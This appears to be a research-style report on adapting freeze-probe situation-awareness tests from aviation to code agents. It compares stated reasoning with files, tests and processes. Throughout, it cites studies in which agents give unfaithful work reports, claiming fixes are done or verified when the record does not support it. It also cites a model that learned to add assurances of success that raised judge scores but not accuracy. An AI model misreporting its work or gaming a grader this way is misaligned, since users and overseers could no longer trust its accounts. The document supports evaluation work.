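# Freeze-probe tests of situation awareness for code agents: checking stated reasoning against the actual task state

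## Situation awareness, code agents and the question asked of them

Situation awareness is a term from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. It means a person's ability to perceive what is there during a task, understand what it means and project what comes next. The engineer Mica Endsley defined these three levels, and Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, call her model the de facto definition across domains. Endsley also devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure it. SAGAT is a freeze probe, a test that stops a task, blanks the display and questions the operator about the situation at that moment, as *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) summarises the technique.

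Code agents are language models that work on software by reasoning, running commands and reading the results. Developers who give an agent a task often see little of its work except the agent's own account. A freeze probe is one conceivable way to check whether that account matches the real state of the files, tests and processes, which is much the same question that Endsley put to pilots.

### Three levels of awareness

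Perception, which Endsley calls Level 1, means registering facts. A pilot on approach reads 600 feet on the altimeter, three miles from the runway. A code agent working on billing software registers that the test of invoice totals fails. Comprehension (Level 2) relates the facts to the goal. The pilot realises that 600 feet is too low at that distance. The agent works out that the test fails because the code rounds the tax on every line of the invoice when it should round only the sum. Projection (Level 3) predicts what will happen next. The pilot expects to come down short of the runway without more power. The agent expects that rounding only the sum will fix the invoice test but break refunds, because the refund code calls the same function and relies on rounded figures.

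The levels also apply outside aviation. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) applies them to the reports that pass between people and AI systems when one takes over a task from the other. In its example, a useful report conveys that a door is locked, that it blocks progress towards the goal, and that whoever takes over will soon need a particular key. On this view, a list of accurate facts reaches only the lowest level. An agent that can list the result of every test in a repository has not yet shown that it understands why any of them fails.

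AI safety researchers use the almost identical phrase "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of itself and its own circumstances. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warned against confusing this with awareness as philosophers and psychologists use the word. *Me, Myself, and AI* measures it with over 13,000 questions, some of which ask a model to decide whether a prompt comes from an internal evaluation or from real deployment. "Test awareness" is a clearer name for this, since an agent can have it and still not know why the invoice test fails. The literature mixes it with situation awareness. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), for example, puts the *Me, Myself, and AI* questions under the same heading as SA-Bench, which tests language models on perception, comprehension and projection.

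### How a code agent works

A code agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, which carries out actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how they interact in Codex, OpenAI's code agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then either writes a final message or requests a tool call, such as a shell command that lists a directory. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model writes a message without a tool call.

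When asked to fix failing tests, Claude Code typically runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits the code and runs the tests again, according to Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude Code works*. A run is one attempt at one task, from first step to submission. Few of the steps in a run are edits. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 22,714 runs from two benchmarks of real software problems, where the median run had 52 steps and two edits.

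All the information the model has about a particular task is in its context window, the limited stretch of text that it can process at once. The window holds the request, the model's earlier output and the results of its tool calls. The files are stored outside it, on a developer's machine or, in many benchmarks, in a container, an isolated environment with its own file system and processes. A change in the container reaches the model only through a tool result or a notice from the harness. If the agent reads a file at step 10 and a script rewrites it at step 15, the old text stays in the context window. Claude Code handles this case by adding a note when a file that the model has read changes on disk. A test result that a later edit has made obsolete is harder to detect, since only rerunning the test will reveal the change.

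Long runs can also leave an agent with an incomplete picture of the task. When the context window nears its limit, the harness replaces the record of the run with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. An agent can therefore reason flawlessly from its context and still be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose report of "done" was "true about its context and false about the repository".

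### Four things that can come apart

The task state is the set of machine-checkable facts about the work at a given step, such as file contents, test results and running processes. It includes facts that the agent has never looked at. The task state is distinct from three things that might be taken for the agent's "understanding", and evidence from 2026 suggests that none of the three can safely be used in place of another.

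One is what the model represents internally. Silva and colleagues recorded the activations inside two models as they worked on code, and trained simple classifiers to read facts about the program from them. They scored these hidden-state classifiers by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. The best classifier reached 0.83 at detecting whether the current code passed its tests. Classifiers trained on randomly shuffled labels stayed at 0.50, so the signal was in the activations. Silva and colleagues note that the activations also carry information about the task, so part of the score may reflect how hard the task looks rather than the state of the code. The same doubt applies to their more striking result, that classifiers could predict the outcome of edits up to roughly 25 steps before the agent made them.

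A model's output may not reflect a fact even when the fact is present in its activations. *Claim Laundering* (2026) compares two ways of predicting whether an agent's last action took effect: the decision model's own output score, and a classifier that reads the model's hidden states. The classifiers reached 0.74 to 0.79, which was 0.16 to 0.24 higher than the output scores. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the output scores reached 0.53 to 0.65, while the classifiers separated success from failure perfectly. The activations held evidence that a step had failed, but the output matched a written record that said it had succeeded. The tasks involved phones and shopping, not programming, and the paper cautions that a readable signal does not show how the model uses it.

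Stated reasoning is what the agent writes about its work during the run without being prompted by a probe. Even when it is correct, the agent's next action may not follow from it. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) describes an agent that had to reconstruct a causal network in which one node, U, has no parents. Its algorithm returned two arrows pointing into U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the constraint, then reversed the arrows without asking why they had appeared, and the run failed. A judge model flagged this pattern, an acknowledged conflict that the next action does not resolve, in 16 of 44 runs. Of those, 15 failed, compared with 13 of the 28 unflagged runs. In a second model family, the failure rates were closer, at 75% for flagged runs and 55% for unflagged ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

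An agent's closing message to the user also counts as stated reasoning, and mismatches between these messages and the task state are well documented. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the records of the work behind them. In 37.24% of the reports, the records contradicted or did not support at least one claim. Because this figure includes unsupported claims, it is not the share of reports containing a falsehood. In one case, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added calls to set up the tables and said they would now exist in time. They did not, because the setup routine discarded every command that began with a comment, and all the commands it received did. The agent discovered this only after the user had hit the same errors and challenged it.

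That last detail matters for the remaining item, the probe answer, which is what the agent says about the task state when somebody asks. A question adds text to the context window and may set off thinking, or a fresh look at the files, that the run itself would never have included. Had someone asked about the tables just after the edit, the agent would presumably have repeated its mistake if it had to answer from the record, and might have caught it if it could go and look. Answers can also undersell what an agent has seen. In Theory of Code Space, the nearest published relative of a freeze probe for code agents, Gemini 3 Flash reported only the last three to five components it had examined, according to gonzoml, in *Do Code Agents Actually Understand the Code They're Working With?*

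### What a passing test leaves open

Suppose the invoice test passes at the end of a run. The test log ends with the same line whether the agent found the rounding error, wrote a special case for the amounts in the test, or fixed the function by accident while tidying it and then attributed the failure to something else in its closing message.

Real cases of this sort are easy to find. *AgentSWE* (2026), which has code agents build other agents, describes a builder running on GPT-5.6 Sol that vouched for its final program on both development cases, although the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The file might well have worked, but the agent had not observed it working. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counts an agent's statement that it has verified a fix as supported only if a relevant check ran on the delivered code after the last change to the source. Passing the official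 tests is not enough. Under this rule, a reviewer confirmed 22 unsupported statements among 510 complete runs in one arm and 32 among 510 in the other. These rates are far below the 37% reported by Yang and colleagues, but they examined every checkable claim in a report, while this count covers only one. The reviewer was also a single AI assistant, which is a reason for caution about the exact figures.

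A pass can be ambiguous even as evidence about the code. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) distinguishes the check requested, whether it reached the target code, its result, the agent's claim to have finished, and whether the software behaves adequately in general. If the test runner crashes before reaching the code, the paper records the result as unknown, not as a failure. It also notes that the program under repair helps produce the evidence about itself, so an edit can change which operation a "pass" is evidence of.

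Failure is also a poor guide to what the agent understood. *AgentSWE* examined agents' final reports and found that the record contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion. On Endsley's definition, an agent that stops short but accurately describes what is still broken has better situation awareness than one that finds a working patch by luck, yet a benchmark that scores only the final tests ranks the lucky agent higher. The final tests also come only once, after perhaps fifty steps, and don't show where in the run the agent lost track of the task state.

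### Two questions for a freeze probe

A freeze probe would question a code agent in the middle of a run and score its answers against the task state. Its value depends first on whether accurate answers at chosen points predict correct outcomes. Some correlation would be unsurprising, because easy tasks produce both accurate answers and working code. It would be harder to show that runs with accurate answers at step 20 succeed more often than other runs of the same task.

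It depends just as much on what happens when the agent can shape its answers. An answer may reflect the probe or its scoring instead of the understanding that guides the agent's actions, which this report calls "tailoring". Training can produce similar behaviour without any planning by the model. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts the output of software tools. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, and its scores from an AI judge rose while its accuracy did not. The same pressure will apply to probe answers if developers ever use them to select or train agents.

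As of December 2026, no published study appears to run SAGAT by name on code agents. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, come closest in theory. They define an AI system's own situation awareness on Endsley's three levels, argue that fluent output can mask a deep divergence, and leave how to measure it as an open research question. SA-Bench uses the three levels but does not test code agents. The audits of work reports do test code agents, but they examine accounts that the agents volunteered, mostly at the end. Most of the comparison between pilots and code agents therefore rests on analogous work. The direct evidence establishes that code agents' accounts are often wrong, but it is an inference that a freeze probe would catch the errors as it does with pilots. The analogy is imperfect because a pilot facing a blank display can answer only from memory,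 while a code agent's record stays in its context window unless someone removes it.

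## How a freeze-probe test is run with human operators

SAGAT normally needs a simulator, because stopping the task must not endanger anyone. Endsley developed it in the late 1980s, and most of its early users tested fighter pilots in simulated combat. She gave rules for running it in a chapter of Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). She thought it might be possible to question one pilot in a real aircraft while another flew, but advised extreme caution.

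### Deciding what to ask

Before writing questions, the experimenter has to find out what an operator needs to know. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes the usual method, goal-directed task analysis. An analyst interviews people who know the job and uses their answers to build a hierarchy of the operator's goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision depends on. For example, to meet the goal of keeping aircraft from colliding, an air traffic controller must perceive where each aircraft is, understand its intended course and what the weather implies for it, and project whether two courses will cross. Each of these requirements can become a question, so the query bank covers all three of Endsley's levels.

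The analysis takes a lot of work. In another chapter of Garland and Endsley, Michelle Robertson and Endsley describe one for aircraft maintenance at a major airline. To cover a single type of routine check, they interviewed three supervisors and eight technicians, watched the work and read the available documentation.

Endsley wants the query bank to cover everything the operator must know because people shift their attention to whatever they expect to be tested on. Suppose an experimenter evaluating a new radar display asks only about enemy aircraft. Pilots who notice this will watch the enemy more closely and their fuel less, so the display will appear to have improved their awareness when they have only shifted their attention. An experimenter may insist on certain questions at every freeze, but should then mix them with a random sample from the whole bank. The experimenter can leave out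 questions that the simulation cannot support, such as ones about malfunctions that never occur in it.

### From practice to resumption

Participants know that freezes may occur. The experimenter explains how to answer each question, then runs several practice trials with frequent freezes. Three to five practice freezes are usually enough, according to Endsley's chapter. Practice probably also makes the freezes less surprising. Richard Pew, writing in the same volume, cites an experiment by Wickens and Prevett in which people responded more slowly to the first interruption than to later ones, but no less accurately. During the test, participants should perform the task as they normally would and treat the questions as secondary.

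The freezes come at random times. In an earlier study, Endsley found that participants work out the pattern if freezes come at fixed times or always follow a certain kind of event. They can then prepare for a freeze, or take it as a sign that something important has just happened. Her informal rule is to have no freezes in the first three to five minutes of a trial, so that participants have time to build a picture of the situation, and to keep freezes at least a minute apart.

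Pew praised SAGAT for forcing experimenters to decide in advance what they want to assess. But he pointed out that, because the freezes are randomly timed, it cannot show what an operator knew at a particular, perhaps critical, moment. Endsley accepts that some freezes will come when little is happening, and suggests sorting the answers afterwards by what was happening at the time.

Once the displays are blank, a computer presents questions drawn at random from the bank. If several people share the simulation, they all stop together and may not talk. There is rarely time for the whole bank, and it might seem sensible to ask only what matters most at that moment. Endsley gives three reasons against this:

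- Information that seems unimportant to the participant may still have secondary importance.
- The participant may not know the fact that makes a question urgent, such as the sudden appearance of another aircraft.
- A set of questions confined to top priorities would tell participants where to look when the task resumes.

Drawing the questions at random does not remove such hints, but it makes them less useful.

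Participants who are unsure should give their best guess, because operators also rely on default values and past experience in real decisions. They can skip a question if they are not comfortable guessing. The task resumes after a set time, even if questions remain. Endsley used stops of two minutes, and up to three of them in a 15-minute trial, without ill effects. Others worried that interruptions might disturb the awareness they were meant to measure. Endsley's test with six fighter pilots found no significant effect on their performance, but she still advised cautious experimenters to run half their trials without freezes as a check.

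### Scoring the answers

The simulator records the true state of each item at the moment of the freeze, which works well for facts such as speed and altitude. For questions about comprehension and projection, the simulator may have no correct answer, so an experienced observer with access to all the information supplies one. Scores at these higher levels therefore depend partly on expert judgment, although people generally call SAGAT an objective measure.

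An answer counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance band around the true value. Endsley's chapter gives the example of a pilot who is allowed to be 10 miles per hour off the actual groundspeed. At a true speed of 400, an answer of 392 would be correct, while 385 and 200 would be equally wrong because the method ignores the size of the error. Endsley considers this easier to handle than absolute error. However, somebody has to decide how precise the operator needs to be, and a band that is too wide or too narrow will give everyone similar scores.

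Questions the participant saw but did not answer count as wrong, while questions that never came up do not count. Endsley does not give the reason for the first rule, but it follows from the invitation to guess. If skipped questions dropped out of the score, a pilot who answered only the two questions he was sure of would get 100%. The rule also makes guessing worthwhile, so a participant who knows nothing will still get about a third of three-option questions right.

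Endsley tabulates the results separately for each question. She had found 30 to 60 samples per question adequate for each design when the same people tried every design. If pilots answer a question correctly 70% of the time, 30 independent answers give a standard error of about 8 percentage points and 60 give about 6, so even with 60 answers per display, only fairly large differences between two displays will stand out. Right-or-wrong data also violate the assumptions of analysis of variance, the usual test for comparing averages. Endsley recommends applying an arcsine transformation first or using a test designed for this kind of data, such as chi-square.

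### SACRI and the problem of the quiet plant

Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø describe a version for nuclear control rooms, the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), in Garland and Endsley. They worked at Halden in Norway with a full simulation of a reactor at Loviisa, Finland. Its questions are about trends instead of exact values. They cover 35 quantities, such as the level in the pressuriser, the vessel that keeps the reactor's coolant under pressure. Each quantity has three questions: how it has changed compared with the recent past, how it compares with its normal status, and how it will change over the next few minutes. The resulting 105 questions have fixed answers such as "increase", "same" and "decrease".

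A typical scenario lasts about two hours and includes several faults. At each freeze, the operators turn away from the displays and answer 12 questions, which a computer draws at random while keeping an even spread across plant processes and time frames. One scenario had 13 freezes, and so 156 questions. Each of the 105 possible questions comes up about once in nine freezes, so meeting Endsley's standard of 30 samples per question would take more than 260 freezes. SACRI avoids needing that many by pooling the answers into an overall score.

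The scoring differs from SAGAT's as well. Most quantities in a plant may be steady at any given moment, which makes the percentage of correct answers misleading. If two of the 12 quantities are drifting, an operator who answers "same" every time gets 83% right and misses everything that matters. Collier and Follesø therefore sort the answers into four kinds:

| | Operator reports a drift | Operator reports no drift |
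|---|---|---|
| **Significant drift in the log** | Hit | Miss |
| **No significant drift in the log** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

It is unclear from these definitions what happens to an operator who reports a rise when the level is falling.

From the four counts they calculate A′, a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, which studies how well people tell signals from noise. In its usual form, with H for the share of real drifts that the operator reported and F for the share of steady quantities wrongly reported as drifting, the formula for H ≥ F is:

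A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

A perfect operator scores 1, and one whose two rates are equal scores 0.5, which is chance. The operator who always answers "same" therefore scores 0.5, because both rates are zero. If two operators each catch 80% of the drifts, but one raises false alarms on 20% of the steady quantities and the other on 60%, they score about 0.88 and 0.69. A second statistic measures response bias, the general tendency to report drifts or not.

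The early results were encouraging but came from very few people. In a study of six Halden staff, a ranking of their competence made in advance agreed well with their scores, and scores fell just after a fault began. The researchers sometimes stopped a text list of alarms from updating while a graphical overview stayed live. Unexpectedly, when the list started updating again, the average score of the three stronger participants dropped from 0.81 to 0.62. Collier and Follesø suggest that the two live displays together may have given them too much to take in, so more current information may not always help. However, three people are too few to justify redesigning an alarm system, particularly since stopping the list produced no corresponding gain.

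### SPAM: leaving the displays on

Francis Durso and his colleagues developed SPAM, in which operators answer similar questions while their displays stay visible. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) argue that awareness may sometimes consist of knowing where to find a fact. A controller need not memorise an aircraft's call sign if he or she can find it on the screen when it is time to talk to the pilot. Because nearly everyone answers correctly with the information in view, SPAM measures response time.

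The idea goes back to a pilot study of chess in Garland and Endsley. Durso's group had a novice, an intermediate player and an expert watch games that a computer played against itself. In one game they asked 18 questions with the board in view, and in another they removed the pieces before each of 18 questions. With the board in view, the expert answered fastest and the novice slowest. With the pieces gone, the players differed only marginally in the number of correct answers, and most clearly on questions about the future. Since there was only one player at each level, the effect of skill can't be separated from other differences between the three people. Durso's group also had a practical motive, because they wanted to study air traffic controllers and expected that any method that took controllers away from the radar screen would disrupt their work and arouse suspicion.

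In the 1999 experiment, 12 air traffic control instructors handled simulated traffic while a landline rang from time to time. When the controller picked up, the experimenter read out a question, such as which of two flights was lower, then started a timer and stopped it at the answer. Controllers took almost 10 seconds to pick up and about 4 more to answer.

The same controllers also completed a SAGAT condition, in which a laptop beeped, the scenario froze, and they turned away from the radar to answer one question. As expected, they got fewer answers right than in the SPAM condition. The condition differed slightly from Endsley's rules for SAGAT because an expert had helped choose the questions and their timing in advance, whereas she draws both at random. The comparison is therefore better evidence about visible and hidden displays than about her full procedure.

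A slow answer in SPAM may only mean that the controller is busy. *Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM)*, a reference page on the technique, raises this objection and replies that it matters less if awareness simply means knowing where to look. This reply is incomplete, because a controller may know where to look and still respond late when two aircraft are converging. Timing the answer separately from the pick-up solves part of the problem, since a busy controller can let the phone ring, but workload will still add some time to the answer. Questions asked during the task may also bias the results by directing participants to the relevant information, as Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018) note in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*.

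Durso and colleagues found a problem that affects both methods. In the SAGAT condition, controllers who answered more questions about the future correctly had fewer control actions left to perform at the end of the scenario, while those who did better on questions about the present had more left. The sample was small, with three questions of each kind per controller, but the researchers sensibly warned that asking only about the present could lead to a different judgment of an operator or a display than asking about the future. A purely random draw can produce such a one-sided set of questions. Spreading them evenly across past, present and future, as SACRI does, is a simple remedy.

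### Awareness or memory?

SAGAT is much better known than SPAM. De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, found about five times as many papers that mention SAGAT as mention SPAM. They are among SAGAT's sharpest critics, and several of their objections concern memory.

The simplest objection to freeze probes is that people forget while they are answering. De Winter and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Leo Gugerty, in which participants lost spatial information about a moving scene over the 14 seconds they took to report it. Endsley had already reported two experiments in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), and concluded that the technique does not intrude on normal behaviour or suffer from the limits of human memory. Participants could answer for five or six minutes into a freeze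 without any sign of memory decay. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, since exact positions in a moving scene may well fade faster than a trained pilot's sense of how a fight is going.

Another objection is that operators can use knowledge they cannot report. Experienced drivers change gear without thinking about it, and a skilled operator may respond correctly to a signal without being able to recall it. De Winter and colleagues write that "what an operator reports in a query does not necessarily reflect his/her knowledge". They recount three replies from Endsley: that people can retrieve such details from long-term memory, that multiple-choice questions make retrieval easier, and that participants who expect questions will remember more. The last reply is hard to reconcile with her fighter pilots' statements that they did the task as usual, because people who memorise things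 in case of a freeze are doing it differently. De Winter and colleagues also ask whether the extra memorising uses up capacity that the task needs.

Endsley's experiments do not answer the most serious objection, that some information never enters memory because the operator has no reason to remember it. De Winter and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which teams planned a task together by voice alone, with video, or over a data link. SAGAT scores got worse as the equipment got richer, probably because people with better equipment had less to remember. A manager who went by the scores would still have chosen voice alone. Similarly, Durso and colleagues cite research by Endsley and Mark Rodgers in which controllers were surprisingly poor at recalling facts normally visible to them. Under SAGAT, this counts as a gap in awareness, but on Durso's view it may not be one as long as the screen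 is available.

The objection is strong for Level 1 questions about facts the operator could check at a glance. It is weaker for Level 3 questions, because no display shows whether a pilot expects two aircraft to conflict in five minutes. Even then, blanking the screen removes facts the pilot would use to work out the answer. Operators also sometimes have to rely on what they already have in mind, such as when a display fails or there is no time to search it.

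De Winter and colleagues prefer tracking people's eyes to asking them questions. They had 86 participants watch six dials for about ten minutes and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and the participants wrote down the state of the dials. These answers were poor and only weakly related to how many crossings people detected, while the share of crossings during which they had looked at the right dial correlated with detection at 0.78 across individuals. The eye measure had a considerable advantage, because it is hard to detect a crossing on a dial without looking at it. The freezes also came at regular intervals, which Endsley's rules forbid, and participants had to recall dials that they only needed to monitor. The experiment is good evidence that recall can be a bad guide to monitoring, but it is a less fair test of SAGAT, which Endsley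 reviewed in a 2021 meta-analysis.

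## Building a freeze-probe test for a code agent

Nguyen and colleagues note that freezes remain hard to fit into real-world exercises, but code agents are much easier to stop than pilots. An agent already does nothing while it waits for a command to finish, so the experimenter can make it wait longer. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) describes a debugger that can pause an agent before and after every model query and tool call. Adding it to three existing agents required changing about 40 lines of code in each.

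Choosing the questions, establishing the true answers and deciding what it would mean to blank the display are harder. In an invented example, a code agent is repairing a date parser, a program that turns text such as "29/02/2024" into a date. The repository has 40 tests, and the experimenter freezes the run just after step 14.

### Choosing the questions

Goal-directed task analysis needs little change for code agents. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists medicine, maritime operations and firefighting among the fields that have adapted it. For software repair, an analyst would ask developers what they need to know to fix this kind of fault, then fill in the details from the bug report, the code and the tests. Perception questions about the date parser might ask which tests fail, which files differ from the original and whether a program the agent started earlier is still running.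 A comprehension question might ask which function rejects a particular date, and a projection question might ask which tests would start to fail if the agent deleted a certain check.

A quicker method would be to have a model write the questions from the record of the run. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, did this for 37 repair tasks, with four checkpoints in each. A model extracted facts from the record, such as failures, decisions and remaining risks, and turned the more important ones into questions, of which 4,799 passed a validity filter. This suited their purpose of measuring how much of the record reaches the user through the agent's reports. But a test of situation awareness built this way would miss parts of the task that the agent never examined. If the agent never opens the module that prints dates, the record will contain no facts about that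 module and the model will write no questions about it, although the agent's awareness is probably worst there. A question bank drawn from the task would include those questions.

Some questions are too easy to be useful in a probe. In *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, Li, Su and Lyu (2026) built a benchmark of reasoning about whole repositories by taking existing tests and hiding the expected value. The model might have to work out how many items a cache holds after a long series of operations in several files. They chose this over asking for the value of a variable at a given line, which a model can often read off a nearby assignment. They also changed the programs' inputs and reran the programs to get new answers, since models may have memorised public code. A freeze probe on a well-known project needs a similar precaution, or the agent may answer from its training data instead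 of from the run.

### Where the true answers come from

A snapshot of the container replaces the simulator's log. It needs to cover the files, test results and running processes. For the files, AgentStepper saves a separate version of the repository after every tool call, so the experimenter can see what each step changed.

The files alone may not show the actual task state. Suppose the agent started a web server at step 6 and corrected the parser at step 12. The server may still be running the old parser, which it loaded into memory when it started. If so, a comparison of files would show the correction, but anyone using the server would still get the old behaviour. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for systems that undo an agent's steps. If a system restores the files but leaves the processes running, the two no longer match, so DeltaBox saves both together.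 Each checkpoint takes about 11 milliseconds, which is fast enough to make one after every step.

The test results have to come from a fresh run, because the last results in the record may be older than the last edit. The experimenter should run the tests in a copy of the container, since tests can create or change files. Results that vary between runs can't serve as an answer key, and Li and colleagues excluded tests that depend on randomness, the clock or outside services. A date parser is likely to have a few of these, such as a test of the word "tomorrow". Running all the tests several times will expose most of the unstable ones, but will probably miss a test that fails only at midnight or at the end of a month.

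A fact about the task state can be true only briefly, as in one run that Xu and colleagues recorded. An agent working on pytest, a testing tool, wanted to compare its patch with the original code. It issued a command to back up its modified files, put the originals back and run the tests. The shell crashed after restoring the originals but before running any tests, so the repository did not contain the fix until the agent restored its patch from the backup. A tester who froze the run in that gap could have asked the agent whether the fix was in place. Xu and colleagues did save snapshots of the files, but they used these to check whether the repair worked and took the answers to their questions from the record of the run. Their method therefore cannot catch an agent when the record of its run is out of date.

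Projection questions are easier to grade for code agents than for humans, where an expert often has to judge what would have happened next. To find out which tests would fail without a check, the experimenter deletes the check in a copy and runs the tests. The question should name the action, because language models usually choose their output partly at random, and two copies of the same agent may take different next steps. If the experimenter wants to know whether the agent can predict its own next edit, the original agent has to continue and make one. In *ANTE* (2026), the agent predicts whether each command will run cleanly before executing it, and can label a prediction as unsure without withdrawing it.

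### Questioning a copy

Questions asked during a freeze may change what a pilot pays attention to when he resumes flying. With a code agent, the experimenter can avoid this problem by questioning a fork, which is a copy of the agent. For example, after step 14, the experimenter saves the conversation and the container, starts a second agent from both, adds the question to the second conversation and records the answer. The experimenter can then discard the copy, and the original continues from step 14 without seeing the question.

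Xu and colleagues questioned forked copies of agents. In all 86 forks they checked, the copy's history matched the original's. The copies made no tool calls and changed no files. A freeze probe needs the same checks, because a copy that has lost part of the history is no longer the agent under test.

The conversation is easy to copy because it is only text, but a running container is harder. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that with Docker, the usual container software, an agent framework has to stop the container, save its files and restart it, which loses whatever was in memory. The system it presents copies a container while it runs, including its processes and internal network connections. For one large chip-design program, this took about one second instead of 86. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary sandbox copies still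 don't capture the state of outside services. If the copy updates a shared database while looking for an answer, the database changes for the original too. The simplest solution is to cut the copy off from such services, though this prevents it from investigating some questions.

Discarding the copy matters because answers can affect later work. In *Second Thought* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), four copies of the agent reason alongside it while it waits for each tool result. One checks the assumptions behind the current plan, and another works out what to do after each likely result, which is close to what a freeze probe would ask. The copies' thoughts then go back into the main conversation. The agents took fewer turns on average in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and solved significantly more tasks in two of them. Sun and colleagues intended this improvement, but in a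 freeze probe it would contaminate the result, because an agent that read its own probe answers might do better than one that nobody had questioned.

Forking also relaxes several of Endsley's rules. The experimenter can put each question to a separate copy, so the agent can't pick up hints from earlier questions, and can ask the whole bank at a single freeze if there is enough computing power. The timing no longer has to be random, because the freeze leaves no trace in the original run. This answers Pew's complaint that SAGAT cannot examine a chosen moment. With a snapshot of every step, the experimenter can wait until a run has failed, go back to the edit that caused the failure and ask what the agent knew just before it.

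However, the copy still reads the question, so the wording may influence its answer, and the copy may work out something the original had never considered. Xu and colleagues turned off the model's thinking mode for their measurements, which limits new reasoning but cannot rule it out, because a model also does some reasoning while it writes the answer. Forking also doesn't help if the agent's initial instructions mention freezes, because the original has then read the warning too. Endsley tells her participants to expect freezes, but it is better not to tell a code agent.

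### What counts as the display?

The nearest equivalent of blanking a pilot's screens seems to be switching off the agent's tools, so it cannot open a file or run a test. The agent still has the transcript in its context window, though, like a pilot who has lost the live instruments but kept a printout of all their earlier readings. Three conditions are worth comparing.

With its tools off and its transcript intact, the agent can use its whole record but cannot add to it. Xu and colleagues tested this condition, and copies of the agent answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. A new instance of the same model, which had not done the work, scored 92.7% when given the full record. When they removed the original agent's reasoning from the record, the score fell only to 89.0%.

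The similarity between agent and reader is to be expected, since the same model with nearly the same text in its context should give nearly the same answers. This similarity shows that the condition measures whether the agent can find a fact in its record or work it out from there. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the agent was using the fact in its work, while a wrong answer is more informative because the agent had the evidence available and still failed. The figures are also slightly inflated, since Xu and colleagues dropped questions that the fresh reader always got wrong.

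The experimenter can make the condition harder by asking about facts that the record implies but does not state. In *TrajLong*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do something similar to turn agents' runs into training material. They start with a complete version of a file, replay the agent's edits in order and ask a model for the contents at a given point. They cut the record before the agent next reads the file, so the model has to combine the edits itself and cannot copy the answer. In the date parser example, the agent might edit one function at steps 9, 12 and 13 without reopening it. At step 14, the experimenter could ask what the function now returns for "01/02/24".

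Switching off the tools also stops the agent from rereading files before it acts, which is a useful habit. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined what happens when a file changes while an agent is working on it. Claude Code's editing tool rejects an edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it, but those of Codex and Gemini CLI do not. In all 99 valid runs with real models, the other party's change survived anyway, because the agent reread the file or only added to it. An agent that checks before acting may work well even when its picture of the task is out of date. With the tools off, it should be able to answer that it would need to look. Endsley counts unanswered questions as wrong, but here it makes sense to ask for a best guess as well and score the two answers separately. "I would need to run the tests" is a good answer just after an edit, but not when the test results are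 already three lines further up in the agent's context.

**Cutting or summarising the transcript** comes closer to testing memory, but the result depends on what the experimenter removes. If only the task description is left, the agent has to guess, and its score is a useful baseline. If only the tool results are removed, the agent has to rely on what it wrote about them. If a summary replaces the transcript, the result depends as much on the summary as on the agent.

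Summaries can lose a great deal of information. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, had twelve models shorten the history to about a tenth of its length partway through, and let the agent continue from the summary. On average, the agent finished only 56.7% of the tasks. Some summaries left out facts, and the agent repeated work until it ran out of steps. Others presented tentative evidence as settled, and the agent tended to stop too early. A freeze probe straight after the summary could distinguish these problems, since the agent would be unable to answer if facts were missing and would answer wrongly if tentative evidence had been presented as settled.

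On the programming tasks, much of the task state survived outside the transcript. Three quarters of the way through a run, an agent with no history or summary finished 71.9% of the tasks if it could continue from the current files. With the original files and the same number of remaining steps, it finished 15.6%. Adding a summary to the current files raised the figure from 71.9% to 86.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the summary mainly needs to include what the files cannot show, such as earlier decisions, rejected alternatives and unresolved next steps. A query bank for this condition should therefore ask about these details as well as the state of the code.

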